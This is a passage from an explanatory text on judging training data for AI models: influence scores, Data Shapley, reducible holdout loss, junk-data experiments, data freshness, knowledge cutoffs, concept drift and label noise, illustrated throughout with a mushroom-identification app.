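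Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the scores point to the right examples. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentence that had a certain grammatical pattern or stated a certain fact. Where only the first model learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether the scores identified the sentences responsible. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact, and the proportion that did varied with the setting. Earlier work they cite, on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

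This matters more for tracing a belief to its origin than for measuring usefulness. If a page on the genus *Amanita* improves the app's answers about death caps without mentioning them, a high score for it is correct. But builders looking for the page that taught the app the garlic test may not find it at the top of the list.

Changing the training data or method based on influence scores is a harder test of them. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and others, who used the scores to find the documents that made a small language model produce toxic text. Removing the top-scoring tenth of the documents cut toxicity by 10 percent at most. Removing half cut it by 33 percent but made the model 21 percent worse at predicting ordinary text. Scoring single tokens and penalising the harmful ones during training cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The document scores had combined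 harmful passages with the harmless words around them.

In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied influence functions to models of 50 billion weights. Scoring every document during pretraining still takes too much computation, according to *TiKMiX* (2025), which scores whole groups of data instead. *STRIDE* (2026), a method that estimates influence from the effects of changing subsets of the data, took 9.9 hours for a model of 1.38 billion weights trained on 18.2 billion tokens. Two other methods were too slow to finish at that size.

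A related method that needs less computation scores candidates during training. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the weight update that each candidate text would cause and favours texts whose update points towards a target, which adds 4.7 percent to the computation. Models of the GPT-2 family trained on 30 billion selected tokens did better than those trained on the full 200 billion. These models are small by current standards, but the method also worked in further training of a model with 8 billion weights.

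### Data Shapley

Measuring an item's value by removing it is misleading when items overlap. Suppose photographs A and B are nearly identical pictures of one death cap, and C shows an oyster mushroom. Training on A, on B or on both raises the app's test accuracy by 12 points, and C adds 5 points whether or not A and B are included. Removing only A or only B from the full set leaves accuracy unchanged because the other remains. Each therefore gets a value of zero, although removing both would lower accuracy by 12 points.

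*Data Shapley*, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, avoids this by averaging an item's contribution over every subset of the other items. The underlying formula comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

value of i = sum over all subsets S without i of [u(S and i) − u(S)] / (n × number of subsets of that size)

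Here n is the number of items, u(S) is the test score of a model trained on S, and "subsets of that size" means only subsets without i. The same value can be found by adding the items one by one in every possible order and averaging the gain in test score when i is added. Photograph A adds 12 points in the half of the orders where it comes before B and nothing in the other half, so its value is 6. B also gets 6 and C gets 5. The values add up to 17, the gain from the full set.

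These values divide the credit fairly, but they can be a poor guide to what to train on. If an app had room for only two photographs, choosing A and B, which have the highest values, would gain 12 points, while a random pair would gain 15.3 on average. Tian and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why selection by Data Shapley is sometimes no better than chance. The values do not show which parts of the task an item helps with, so the highest-valued items can be mostly duplicates or come from a single category. They instead value each training item separately for each test example, then combine the values so that further help with a well-covered example counts for little. They cite evidence that plain Data Shapley does well when the data include noisy or low-quality items. It therefore seems more reliable for removing bad photographs than for choosing among good ones.

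An exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the data, or 2ⁿ training runs for n items. For the image site's 10,000 photographs, that number has 3,011 digits. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes the usual shortcut, which is to sample random orders and stop adding items once the gains become negligible, but each sampled order still takes many training runs. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) reports that language-model researchers mostly use faster approximations or replace training altogether, for instance by using a language model to estimate an item's value.

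Valuing whole sources is far more practical. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) does this with 64 random orders, training small stand-in models and storing their scores for reuse. The mushroom app's four sources form only 16 subsets, so its builders could compute the values exactly.

### Reducible holdout loss

A learner working through a stream of data needs a score that takes little computation at each step. One candidate is the loss. For a classifier, the loss on a photograph is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the label, so a probability of 90 percent gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 5 percent gives about 3.0. Photographs with a high loss may be the most useful to train on, because the classifier is most wrong about them, but they may also be mislabelled. Some methods therefore use loss to find wrong labels.

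Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, separate the two cases with a second model. They train it on *held-out data*, which come from the same distribution as the training data but which the learner does not train on. The *reducible holdout loss* is the learner's current loss on an example minus the second model's loss on it. Three photographs from the image site show the effect:

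| Photograph | Learner's loss | Held-out model's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the learner, correct label | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Wrong label | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Choosing by the difference between the learner's loss and the held-out model's loss picks the new photograph, while choosing by high loss alone picks the mislabelled one. The held-out model predicts the new photograph's label well, which shows that the label can be learned from other data, but it predicts the wrong label no better than the learner does.

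The subtraction follows from Bayes' rule. Ideally the learner would choose the example that most improves its predictions on the held-out data, but finding that example would mean training on every candidate. By Bayes' rule, an example improves predictions on the held-out data by the same amount as the held-out data improve predictions on the example. That amount is the learner's loss on the example minus the loss of a second model trained on everything the learner has seen as well as the held-out data. Mindermann and colleagues simplify this by using a small second model trained only on the held-out data. In a trial on handwritten digits, the rankings from this simplified version had a correlation of 0.51 with those from a nearly exact one.

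The rough version of reducible-loss selection still works well. When Mindermann and colleagues gave 10 percent of the images in a standard 100-category collection random labels, a model trained on high-loss images reached 4 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for random selection and 60 percent for reducible loss. On a million clothing photographs from the web, the method matched random selection's best result in two passes through the data instead of 50. Scoring ten candidates for every example used takes about 3.3 times as much computation as the training step itself, though many machines can share the work. Even so, the method needed 2.7 times less computation overall in the clothing experiment.

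If a deadly mushroom species is missing from the held-out data, the second model does badly on a correctly labelled photograph of it, and the photograph may score 3.0 minus 2.9, the same as a wrong label. Mindermann and colleagues regard the low priority of unusual examples as an advantage, because such examples seldom appear in the test. But a mushroom app needs to recognize rare deadly species, so its builders would have to include them in the held-out set deliberately.

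This approach has scaled furthest of the three because it needs neither a Hessian nor repeated training runs. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) applied it to language models with a small stand-in model. Later methods use the loss difference to choose individual tokens. In fine-tuning, as *ssToken* (2025) explains, developers usually get the second model by training the original one further on a small, high-quality set for the task. That model becomes outdated as the learner improves, so *BLADE* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) restarts it from the learner's weights at regular intervals and gives it a few updates that include held-out data. *BLADE* also derives its loss difference from the same optimisation problem that influence functions approximate, so the two measures are more closely related than they look. In the paper's experiments across several kinds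 of language-model training, BLADE consistently beat earlier selection methods.

### An experiment with junk posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, directly measured how a whole type of text affects a model. They started with a million public posts from Twitter/X and defined junk in two ways, by engagement and by content. Under the engagement definition, junk posts had under 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while the comparison posts had over 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the content definition, a language model sorted posts into junk, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories, and high-quality posts. The model agreed with human annotators 76 percent of the time.

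Xing and colleagues continued the pretraining of four existing models on 1.22 million tokens of posts, in mixtures from no junk to all junk, then fine-tuned each on 5,000 instructions. Under the engagement definition, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on hard school science questions, answered with step-by-step reasoning, fell as the share of junk rose, from 72.1 percent with no junk to 69.3 percent with half junk and 57.2 percent with only junk. Most of the wrong answers from the model trained on junk contained no reasoning. The other three models lost between 4 and 7 points. Under the content definition, Llama's accuracy fell from 76.6 to 67.7 percent, but mixing in one-fifth good posts prevented the loss.

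Xing and colleagues ran further comparisons for Llama that help to interpret the headline figure. RULER tests the ability to find information in long texts.

| Text used for continued pretraining | Science questions | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long posts nobody engaged with | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Ordinary web text | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |

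Further pretraining on ordinary web text lowered the model's score on the science questions by 10.6 points, and training on junk instead lowered it by another 9.4. About half of the 20-point gap between the untouched model and the junk-trained one therefore comes from continuing pretraining in this way. The damage also depends on how strongly training moves the weights. When the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was cut to one-tenth, the gap between the junk and comparison sets on RULER shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3.

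Later training repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues trained the damaged models on 50,000 instructions, which held 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and separately on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. The instructions helped more, but the best repaired model still scored 17.3 points below the original on the science questions. Some of that gap may again come from continued pretraining itself, rather than lasting damage from the junk.

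The engagement definition combines popularity and length, so Xing and colleagues also tested each separately. Popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points and length alone by 10.0, so the effect does not come only from short posts teaching short answers. Popularity was only weakly correlated with the language model's judgement of content, which suggests that a classifier reading the text could miss much of what made these posts harmful. Why popularity matters is unclear. The junk posts were angrier and more negative than the comparison posts, but Xing and colleagues do not claim that this caused the decline.

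The four models are small, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. A model with 70 billion weights lost 5 points on the hard science questions when it answered without step-by-step reasoning, but that trial had no comparison set, so the continued pretraining itself could have caused the loss. All the posts came from one platform. The experiment is good evidence that further training on popular short posts can harm a model, but weak evidence about how much harm they do when diluted in trillions of tokens of other text.

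### Whatever the test measures

When the quality of data is defined by its effect on the learner, the rating depends on the test used to measure that effect, and data can score well on a test and still do harm. Suppose the app's builders judge new photographs by the app's accuracy on 200 test pictures, 180 of edible species and 20 of poisonous ones. Before training on the new photographs, the app gets 150 of the edible and 18 of the poisonous pictures right, or 84 percent overall. Afterwards it gets 160 and 13 right, or 86.5 percent. The photographs count as good by this measure, even though the app now gets seven pictures of poisonous species wrong instead of two.

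Text can have the same problem, since benchmarks that leave out a dialect give no credit for text written in it. In the experiment by Xing and colleagues, which kind of junk did more damage depended on the test. Popular posts did more damage to reasoning, while short posts did more damage to the ability to find information in long texts and to refuse harmful requests.

The target can also be too close to the test, as with one of the FLUX classifiers. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues build the target for OPUS by searching the pretraining corpus for text that resembles benchmark questions, then report an average gain of 2.2 percent over random selection on ten benchmarks.

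Matlin and colleagues accept that a benchmark captures only one side of an ability, and propose two safeguards. Developers should judge a change to the data on several outcomes, including safety, and reject it if it causes an unacceptable loss on any of them, whatever it gains on the others. Under this rule, the app's builders would reject the new photographs because of the poisonous species. Developers should also test on kinds of tasks that were not used to score the data, so that text gets no credit for teaching only a question format.

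Another reply is that someone has to decide what the learner is for, and a test makes that decision explicit. Developers who filter by resemblance to trusted text make the same decision when they choose that text. Mindermann and colleagues point out that their method could disadvantage rare groups, but that developers could choose a balanced held-out set to specify that every group matters equally.

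That reply is convincing when the test's builders know what to include. But it fails for a poisonous species that nobody thought to photograph for the test, because the score would barely change whether the model trained on pictures of it labelled correctly or on pictures of it labelled edible.

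## Whether information is relevant and current

Any test of whether information is useful reflects what was known when the test was made. The mycologist labelled the app's 200 test pictures on one day. If a species later moves from the edible list to the poisonous one, a photograph that helped the app match those labels may lead it to give a wrong answer.

Topicality has two parts, relevance and freshness, and an item can have one without the other. A 1995 leaflet recommending a species that toxicologists now consider poisonous is relevant to a mushroom app but dangerously out of date. Last night's football result is current but irrelevant to the app. The learner therefore has to check relevance and freshness separately.

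### Relevance

The builders can find pages about mushrooms by training a topic classifier on pages that people or a language model have sorted by subject. It works like a quality classifier, but the job is easier because a page's words usually reveal its subject.

When a task doesn't match any one subject, the builders can compare pages with examples of the task, such as questions that users have asked. A program turns each question and each page into an embedding and computes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a question's embedding were (3, 4), a page at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and a page at (4, −3) would score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. Like a quality classifier, neither this method nor choosing pages by subject checks whether a page is right.

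Selecting for relevance can also narrow the data too far. Builders who keep only pages close to the question "Which mushrooms can I eat?" may lose the pages on deadly lookalikes. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested how much apparently less relevant text contributes. They trained a model of 1.5 billion weights on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources, and nine more models, each without one category of text. After fine-tuning, they tested all of them on 27 sets of questions. Leaving out biomedical papers lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8 percent, and leaving out general web pages lowered them by 4.6 percent. On academic questions, leaving out academic papers raised scores by 2.2 percent, while leaving out web pages lowered them by 5.9 percent.

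Web pages made up 27 percent of the collection and academic papers 13 percent, so the amount of text explains part of the difference. It doesn't explain why leaving out books, only 7 percent of the text, lowered performance by 2.7 percent on average, more than twice as much as leaving out the larger biomedical category. Longpre and colleagues recommend including sources that seem less relevant to the task. Their models were small and had to answer questions on many subjects, so a photo classifier might need less variety. But the builders of the app's language model would do better to keep the other text and repeat the mushroom pages more often.

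### How long a copy stays fresh

Suppose the app keeps a copy of the health authority's species list and refetches the page from time to time. Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, define the freshness of a copy as 1 while it matches the original and 0 once the original has changed. Nobody knows when the next change will come, so they treat changes as independent random events that occur at an average rate λ (a Poisson process).

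Under this model, the probability that the page has not yet changed at time t after a visit is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If the app revisits the page at intervals of length I, its average freshness is the average of this probability between 0 and I. Adding up the probability over the interval gives (1 − e^(−λI)) / λ, and dividing by I gives:

average freshness = (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

The product λI is the average number of changes between visits. Suppose the authority edits its list twice a year on average. The last column uses a second measure from the same paper, *age*, which is how long the copy has been out of date, or zero if the copy is current.

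| Time between visits | λI | Average freshness | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 | 0.79 | 7 days |
| 6 months | 1 | 0.63 | 24 days |
| 12 months | 2 | 0.43 | 79 days |

If an app visits a page as often as the page changes, its copy is out of date 37 percent of the time, because some visits find nothing new and others come after several changes. To keep the copy current 80 percent of the time, the app has to visit a little more than twice as often as the page changes.

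A *crawler*, the program that fetches pages, can't visit every page as often as it changes. Suppose one page changes nine times a day, another changes once a day, and the crawler can make one visit a day. If it visits the slower page at midday, there is a one-in-two chance that the day's change has already happened, in which case the copy stays current for the remaining half day. The visit therefore gains an expected quarter of a day with a current copy. The faster page changes once in each ninth of a day, so a visit in the middle of one of those periods gains only 1/2 × 1/18, or 1/36 of a day. The crawler should visit the slower page and skip the faster one.

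With ten visits a day, the best split in this example is seven for the page that changes more often and three for the other. Cho and Garcia-Molina also prove that visiting all pages equally often always keeps a collection fresher than visiting them in proportion to how often they change.

The advice to stop visiting pages that change very often depends on using freshness as the measure. A copy that is a minute out of date scores no better on freshness than one that is a year out of date. When Cho and Garcia-Molina minimised age instead, for five pages that change between one and five times a day, every page got about one visit a day and the fastest-changing page got slightly more than the others. The calculation also treats all pages and all changes as equally important, so a new advert on the authority's page counts as much as a species moving to the poisonous list. A page of urgent poisoning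 alerts may deserve the crawler's only visit even if it changes hourly. Crawlers can also favour better websites.

To check the random-change model, Cho and Garcia-Molina fetched about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted curve. Daily visits could not distinguish several changes in one day from a single change, and the study was too short for pages that change less than once in four months, which could include many official lists. Even so, *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) describes the assumption as standard and extends the model with imperfect signals that a page has changed.

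### Finding a page's date

A copy can match its page exactly even when the page is out of date. If the authority last edited its list in 2014, the app's copy is fresh by the formula but may be wrong today. Judging this requires the date of the facts, which can be earlier than the publication and crawl dates. Suppose a forum member posts a table from a 1998 field guide in 2024, and a crawler collects the post in 2026. Only the 1998 date helps to decide whether the species still count as edible, and it is the hardest of the three to find.

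Programs look for a web page's publication date in several places. The method in *Focused Crawl of Web Archives to Build Event Collections* (2018) checks the page's address, where many news sites put the date, and the page's code, then takes the earliest date it finds. Site owners can also state in a standard format when they published and last modified a page. Google advises them to do so, but its search engine combines several clues because any one can be wrong.

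*htmldate* (Barbaresi, 2020) is a widely available tool for dating web pages. In its developer's test on 225 pages, reported on the software catalogue PyPI, it found the right date for 83 to 89 percent, depending on the setting, while four other tools found it for 39 to 56 percent. All the test pages had an identifiable date, which many web pages lack. If htmldate finds only a year and the user wants a full date, it fills in a date in the middle of the year, so a page marked "2019" can be given an exact date that doesn't appear on it.

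When a page shows no date, the date a crawler first found it is the latest the text could have been written. *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013) uses search engines' crawl dates to estimate when pages were created. Crawl dates work well for news. *ReGKG-2025* (2026), which reconstructs a missing stretch of a world news database, found a typical delay of 1.2 hours between publication and capture by Common Crawl. In 2.9 percent of its records, the capture came before the stated publication time, so either the extracted date was wrong or the page had changed. Outside the news, archives often capture a page long after its publication, so the crawl date can make an old page look new.

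When a text's date is uncertain, the safe guess depends on what the date is for. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a series of language models, each limited to what people could have known by the end of a given year. It assigns each text the latest date on which someone could have written it, which keeps later knowledge out of the earlier models. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) warns that wrong dates on scanned print can let that knowledge back in. For a mushroom app, the risk is outdated information, so if a list of edible species could date from 1998 or 2024, the app should assume 1998 until someone confirms the list.

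### Knowledge cutoffs

A model trained on old pages is out of date. Longpre and colleagues pretrained four models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned each model on dated examples from five tasks involving news, Twitter posts and science, and tested it on examples from every available year. Each year between the pretraining data and the test lowered scores by 0.4 points on average, and fine-tuning on examples from the right year did not remove this drop. Each year between the fine-tuning data and the test lowered scores by 2.8 points. Scores fell whether the test was older or newer than the model, but faster when it was newer, and the newest model was not the best on tests from the Obama years. A much smaller model with 20 million weights showed almost no drop from old pretraining data.

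Developers usually report a model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when they stopped collecting training data, but the model's knowledge of a subject may end much earlier. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well each model predicted each version. They call the date of the best-predicted version the *effective cutoff*. For the RedPajama models, it was around mid-2019, although their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

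The gap comes from the training data. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama came from versions older than 2023, because web snapshots keep collecting old copies on other sites, and tools that remove duplicates miss many that differ slightly. For models trained on the Pile, the effective cutoff matched the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy, March 2020. The Pile's makers had deliberately included that copy three times, and when developers removed the repeats, the effective cutoff moved earlier. For *New York Times* articles, which are rarely rewritten, the effective cutoff matched the stated one.

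The health authority's list could have the same problem. If crawlers collected it nine times before a correction and once after, nine of the ten copies are wrong, and removing duplicates within each snapshot leaves all ten. Removing duplicates across snapshots may not help either. If the correction replaces one word in a 1,000-word page, the two versions share about 99 percent of their five-word runs. MinHash will almost certainly count them as duplicates, and a program that keeps one at random may keep the uncorrected version. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) does not remove duplicates across months by default, partly because doing so could delete pages in which only a few key facts had changed.

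Tests of newer models show that stated cutoffs are sometimes accurate and sometimes far off. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) asked models 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about financial facts that became public in that month, and looked for the month by which accuracy had dropped to its later, lower level. For Claude Haiku 4.5 this was February 2025, which matches the developer's stated date for reliable knowledge, although the training data run to July 2025. For GPT-6 Astra it was June 2026, two months after the official cutoff. Other models had much larger gaps. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had reliable knowledge only up to September 2023, against a stated cutoff of July 2024. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on financial facts fell to chance ten quarters before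 its stated cutoff. These dates depend on the subject, so a model's knowledge of fungi could end at a different time from its knowledge of company earnings.

Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, and Llama 3.3 70B kept claiming to know financial facts for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. Models can also be wrong about the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used verb tenses to infer which year each model treats as the present, and got 2022 for two Llama 3.2 models with data up to December 2023. A learner that judges whether pages are current therefore needs today's date from a clock.

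### Updating a model over time

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on newer text. Li, Armandpour and colleagues tested this by training a model of 3 billion weights on 114 monthly Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024, one month at a time. When they trained only on new data, the model became much worse at predicting older pages. They then took half of each month's training text from earlier months (*replay*) and lowered the learning rate over time. With both changes, the model did about as well on web text as models retrained from scratch every two years, using 62 percent less computation.

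The best amount of old data to replay depended on how fast a subject changes. Replaying old data helped with mathematics questions and with the documentation of NumPy, a programming library from 1995, but hurt with programming questions from the site Stack Overflow and with the documentation of PyTorch, a library from 2016. For the app, this suggests replaying many old descriptions of mushrooms but few old safety lists.

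Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, found less forgetting when they trained six existing models on educational web pages from after each model's training cutoff. Five of the six improved on questions about later news, and five improved on questions about earlier news. A likely reason is that only 30 to 40 percent of the web addresses in these snapshots were new, so the "new" data already repeated a good deal of older material.

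The averages do not show losses of individual facts. On true-or-false questions about events before its cutoff, the model that improved most, OLMo 2 7B, went from wrong to right on 26 percent and from right to wrong on 9 percent. Guessing accounts for some of these changes. Even so, this kind of average would rise for an app that learned three harmless facts for each warning it lost.

The order of a model's original training data also affects how quickly it learns new facts later. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, invented 25,000 people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024, and trained small models on their yearly records. Models that got the records in chronological order needed 27 to 58 percent fewer steps to learn a new fact than models that got them shuffled, but they answered questions about earlier years poorly. Neighbouring records in chronological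 order usually agree, so a model can predict them without using the year. Shuffling puts conflicting records close together, so using the year helps the model predict them.

### Stale facts, concept drift and facts that don't age

A *stale fact* is a statement that was correct, or accepted by experts, when it was written but no longer is. For example, "The poison hotline is open until six" becomes stale when the hours change. The learner can fix a stale fact by replacing that one statement.

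*Concept drift* is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Suppose an app that identifies mushrooms from photographs has learned in one country that a certain kind of white mushroom is nearly always edible, and the app then becomes popular in a country where a deadly lookalike is common. The species are the same and the app's data is still accurate, but similar photographs should now get a different answer. The thousands of old examples bias the app toward the old answer, which is now wrong.

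Learners usually detect drift from their own errors, because drift doesn't appear as a wrong sentence in the data. One common test, the Drift Detection Method, tracks the error rate p over n checked answers and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It stores the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by twice the stored s, and declares drift at three times the stored s.

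Suppose the mycologist has checked 400 of the app's answers and found 40 wrong. Then p is 0.10 and s is 0.015, and if p + s has never been lower, the warning level is 0.13 and the drift level 0.145. In the new country, 15 of the next 50 answers are wrong. The overall error rate is now 55 in 450, and p + s is 0.138, which triggers the warning. After 50 more answers and another 15 errors, p + s is 0.156, which is above the drift level, so the app retrains on examples collected since the warning.

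The test needs correct labels, and 100 checks at €5 each cost €500. It can also miss the drift that matters most. If the deadly lookalike appears in only 1 percent of photographs, the error rate rises only from 10 to 11 percent, and the test will probably never detect the change. The builders would therefore need a separate count for each dangerous species.

Some facts don't go out of date, such as that amatoxin destroys the liver or that a death cap has a ring and a cup. A careful page on either is as good now as when it was new, and a rule that deletes every page older than five years would remove it without any benefit.

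### Keeping old data with its date

When old and new pages disagree, the builders can keep the old text and put its date in front. Deleting the old pages is simpler, but it also deletes history and any facts that newer pages don't repeat. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, tested dating the text on news articles from 2010 to 2018, with prefixes such as "year: 2014". A model that reads, without dates, that a footballer plays for Real Madrid and also for Juventus tends to spread its confidence over both answers, but both statements can be true when each has its year attached.

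The gain in their tests was modest. On fill-in-the-blank questions about facts that change, a model trained with dates scored 29.6 for 2010 to 2018, and one trained on the same articles without dates scored 28.1. For 2019 and 2020, which the training articles did not cover, the model with dates scored 22.2 and the one without scored 19.8. The advantage was smaller when the training articles covered 2004 to 2018. Dates also made updating easier. The researchers could add new articles with a thirtieth of the steps that retraining took, without the model losing its older knowledge.

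A date is worth attaching when the fact can change, the date is trustworthy and somebody may still need the old version. A user might ask why a grandmother's field guide recommends a mushroom that the app calls deadly, and the app can answer only if it has kept the old recommendation and a record of when it was current. A model may not use the date in an answer, and the same problem arises when a source's name is attached to text. The photo classifier doesn't read dates, so its builders should keep the old photographs and correct their labels.

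The harm from an outdated statement also depends on whether it wrongly calls a mushroom safe or poisonous. A user who trusts an old page may die from eating a species that experts have since found to be toxic, while an outdated warning only keeps the user from eating a safe one. The app can therefore accept undated warnings, but it should not rely on an undated claim that a mushroom is safe.

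## Wrong labels

Most of the wrong captions on the image site were wrong from the start rather than out of date. The mycologist's check of 200 photographs suggests that about 1,800 of the site's 10,000 captions, or 18 percent, are wrong. Researchers call such errors *label noise*. The harm from label noise depends on the number of errors and, often more, on whether they follow a pattern.

### Three kinds of label noise

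To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each caption reads either "edible" or "poisonous" and that 6,000 of the photographs show poisonous species. Of these, 500 show the moonlight mushroom, which many uploaders mistake for the edible oyster mushroom. The same 1,800 errors could fall in three ways:

| Error rate | Wrong among 4,000 edible | Wrong among 500 moonlight | Wrong among 5,500 other poisonous |
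|---|---|---|---|
| Equal across classes | 720 (18%) | 90 (18%) | 990 (18%) |
| Dependent on the class | 1,200 (30%) | 50 (10%) | 550 (10%) |
| Dependent on the example | 1,200 (30%) | 350 (70%) | 250 (4.5%) |

A software fault that scrambles captions at random would produce symmetric noise, which is equal across classes. Cautious uploaders who write "poisonous" whenever they are unsure would produce class-dependent noise, because they would mislabel edible mushrooms more often than poisonous ones. In the last row, the error rate depends on the individual photograph. Uploaders rarely mislabel a red fly agaric but usually mislabel the moonlight mushroom, and they make more mistakes with pictures taken from above.

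Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) define these kinds of noise in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* using a *transition matrix*, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i gets the label j. With ten classes and symmetric noise of 18 percent, each row has 82 percent for the right label and 2 percent for each of the nine wrong ones. With class-dependent noise, the probabilities in each row can take any values, but the same matrix applies to every example. If the noise depends on the example, each one can have its own matrix.

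A classifier tends to learn the most common label for each kind of photograph it can recognise. In the first two rows of the mushroom table, that label is correct for every group. In the last row, 350 of the 500 moonlight mushrooms are captioned "edible", so the classifier learns that they are edible. The overall error rate is still 18 percent, but the errors are concentrated in a poisonous species.

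### More data can make up for random errors

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how many extra examples a learner needs when each label independently has the same probability of being wrong. Their learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of them correct, and chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

A rule that misjudges a share d of the examples disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, with probability d(1 − η), or when the rule is right and the label wrong, with probability (1 − d)η. These add up to η + d(1 − 2η). The correct rule disagrees only with the wrong labels, at rate η, so the two rules' disagreement rates differ by d(1 − 2η).

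Suppose a rule misjudges 5 percent of photographs. If all the captions are right, it disagrees with 5 percent of them and the correct rule disagrees with none. If 20 percent of the captions are wrong, the faulty rule disagrees with 23 percent and the correct rule with 20 percent. If 40 percent are wrong, the figures are 41 and 40 percent. The number of examples needed to detect a difference is proportional to one over the square of that difference, so the number that Angluin and Laird prove sufficient grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the share of wrong labels. That is about 2.8 times as many examples when 20 percent of labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40 percent are. At 50 percent the labels carry no information. By this measure, 10,000 captions with random errors in 18 percent are about as useful as 4,100 correct ones.

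The learner does not have to know η in advance, because it can estimate η from the lowest rate at which any of the rules disagrees with the labels. But finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computation, even when the rules are simple.

The guarantee fails when the error rate depends on the example. Angluin and Laird give a case of this, restated here with mushrooms. Two species are both poisonous. One makes up 90 percent of the photographs, and 48 percent of its captions are wrong. The other makes up 10 percent, and 60 percent of its captions are wrong. The correct rule, that both are poisonous, disagrees with 49.2 percent of all captions, while the rule that only the common species is poisonous disagrees with 47.2 percent. The learner therefore chooses the dangerous rule, although fewer than half the captions are wrong overall, and more photographs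 make that choice more certain. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that if an adversary can place the errors, the noise rate is essentially a lower limit on the error rate that any learner can reach.

### Correcting the loss

When the noise depends only on the class and its rates are known, builders can remove its average effect. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the loss on each label with a corrected one. Let a be the share of poisonous photographs with the caption "edible", and b the share of edible photographs with the caption "poisonous". Let P and E be the ordinary losses for the labels "poisonous" and "edible". Then:

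corrected loss for "poisonous" = [(1 − b) × P − a × E] / (1 − a − b)

corrected loss for "edible" = [(1 − a) × E − b × P] / (1 − a − b)

Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, as in the class-dependent row of the table, and the classifier gives a photograph an 80 percent probability of "poisonous". The ordinary losses are then about 0.2 for "poisonous" and 1.6 for "edible". The corrected losses are (0.7 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.6) / 0.6, or −0.033, and (0.9 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.2) / 0.6, or 2.3. If the mushroom is poisonous, its caption is right 90 percent of the time, and the average corrected loss is 0.9 × (−0.033) + 0.1 × 2.3, or 0.2, which is the same as the ordinary loss with a correct caption. Without the correction, the average would be 0.34.

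The correction makes training less steady. The two possible losses for this photograph were 1.4 apart and are now 2.33 apart, so a single wrong caption has more influence. If both error rates equal η, the gap grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η), and the number of examples needed to average out the fluctuations grows with the square of that factor, as in Angluin and Laird's result.

Natarajan and colleagues also prove that builders can instead weight the two kinds of mistake differently, which is equivalent to moving the classifier's threshold. If a photograph is as likely as not to show a poisonous kind, uploaders with the error rates above caption it "poisonous" 60 percent of the time, so the threshold should be 60 percent instead of 50. On an artificial dataset with 40 percent of the labels corrupted, their methods reached over 88 percent accuracy.

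The correction can do harm when the noise depends on the example. Uploaders caption the moonlight mushroom "edible" 70 percent of the time, but the formula uses the 10 percent average for poisonous species. For the photograph above, the average corrected loss becomes 0.3 × (−0.033) + 0.7 × 2.3, or 1.6, which is the loss for a mushroom that is edible. Training would push the classifier towards "edible" as hard as uncorrected training would if every caption of this mushroom were wrong.

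### Estimating the error rates

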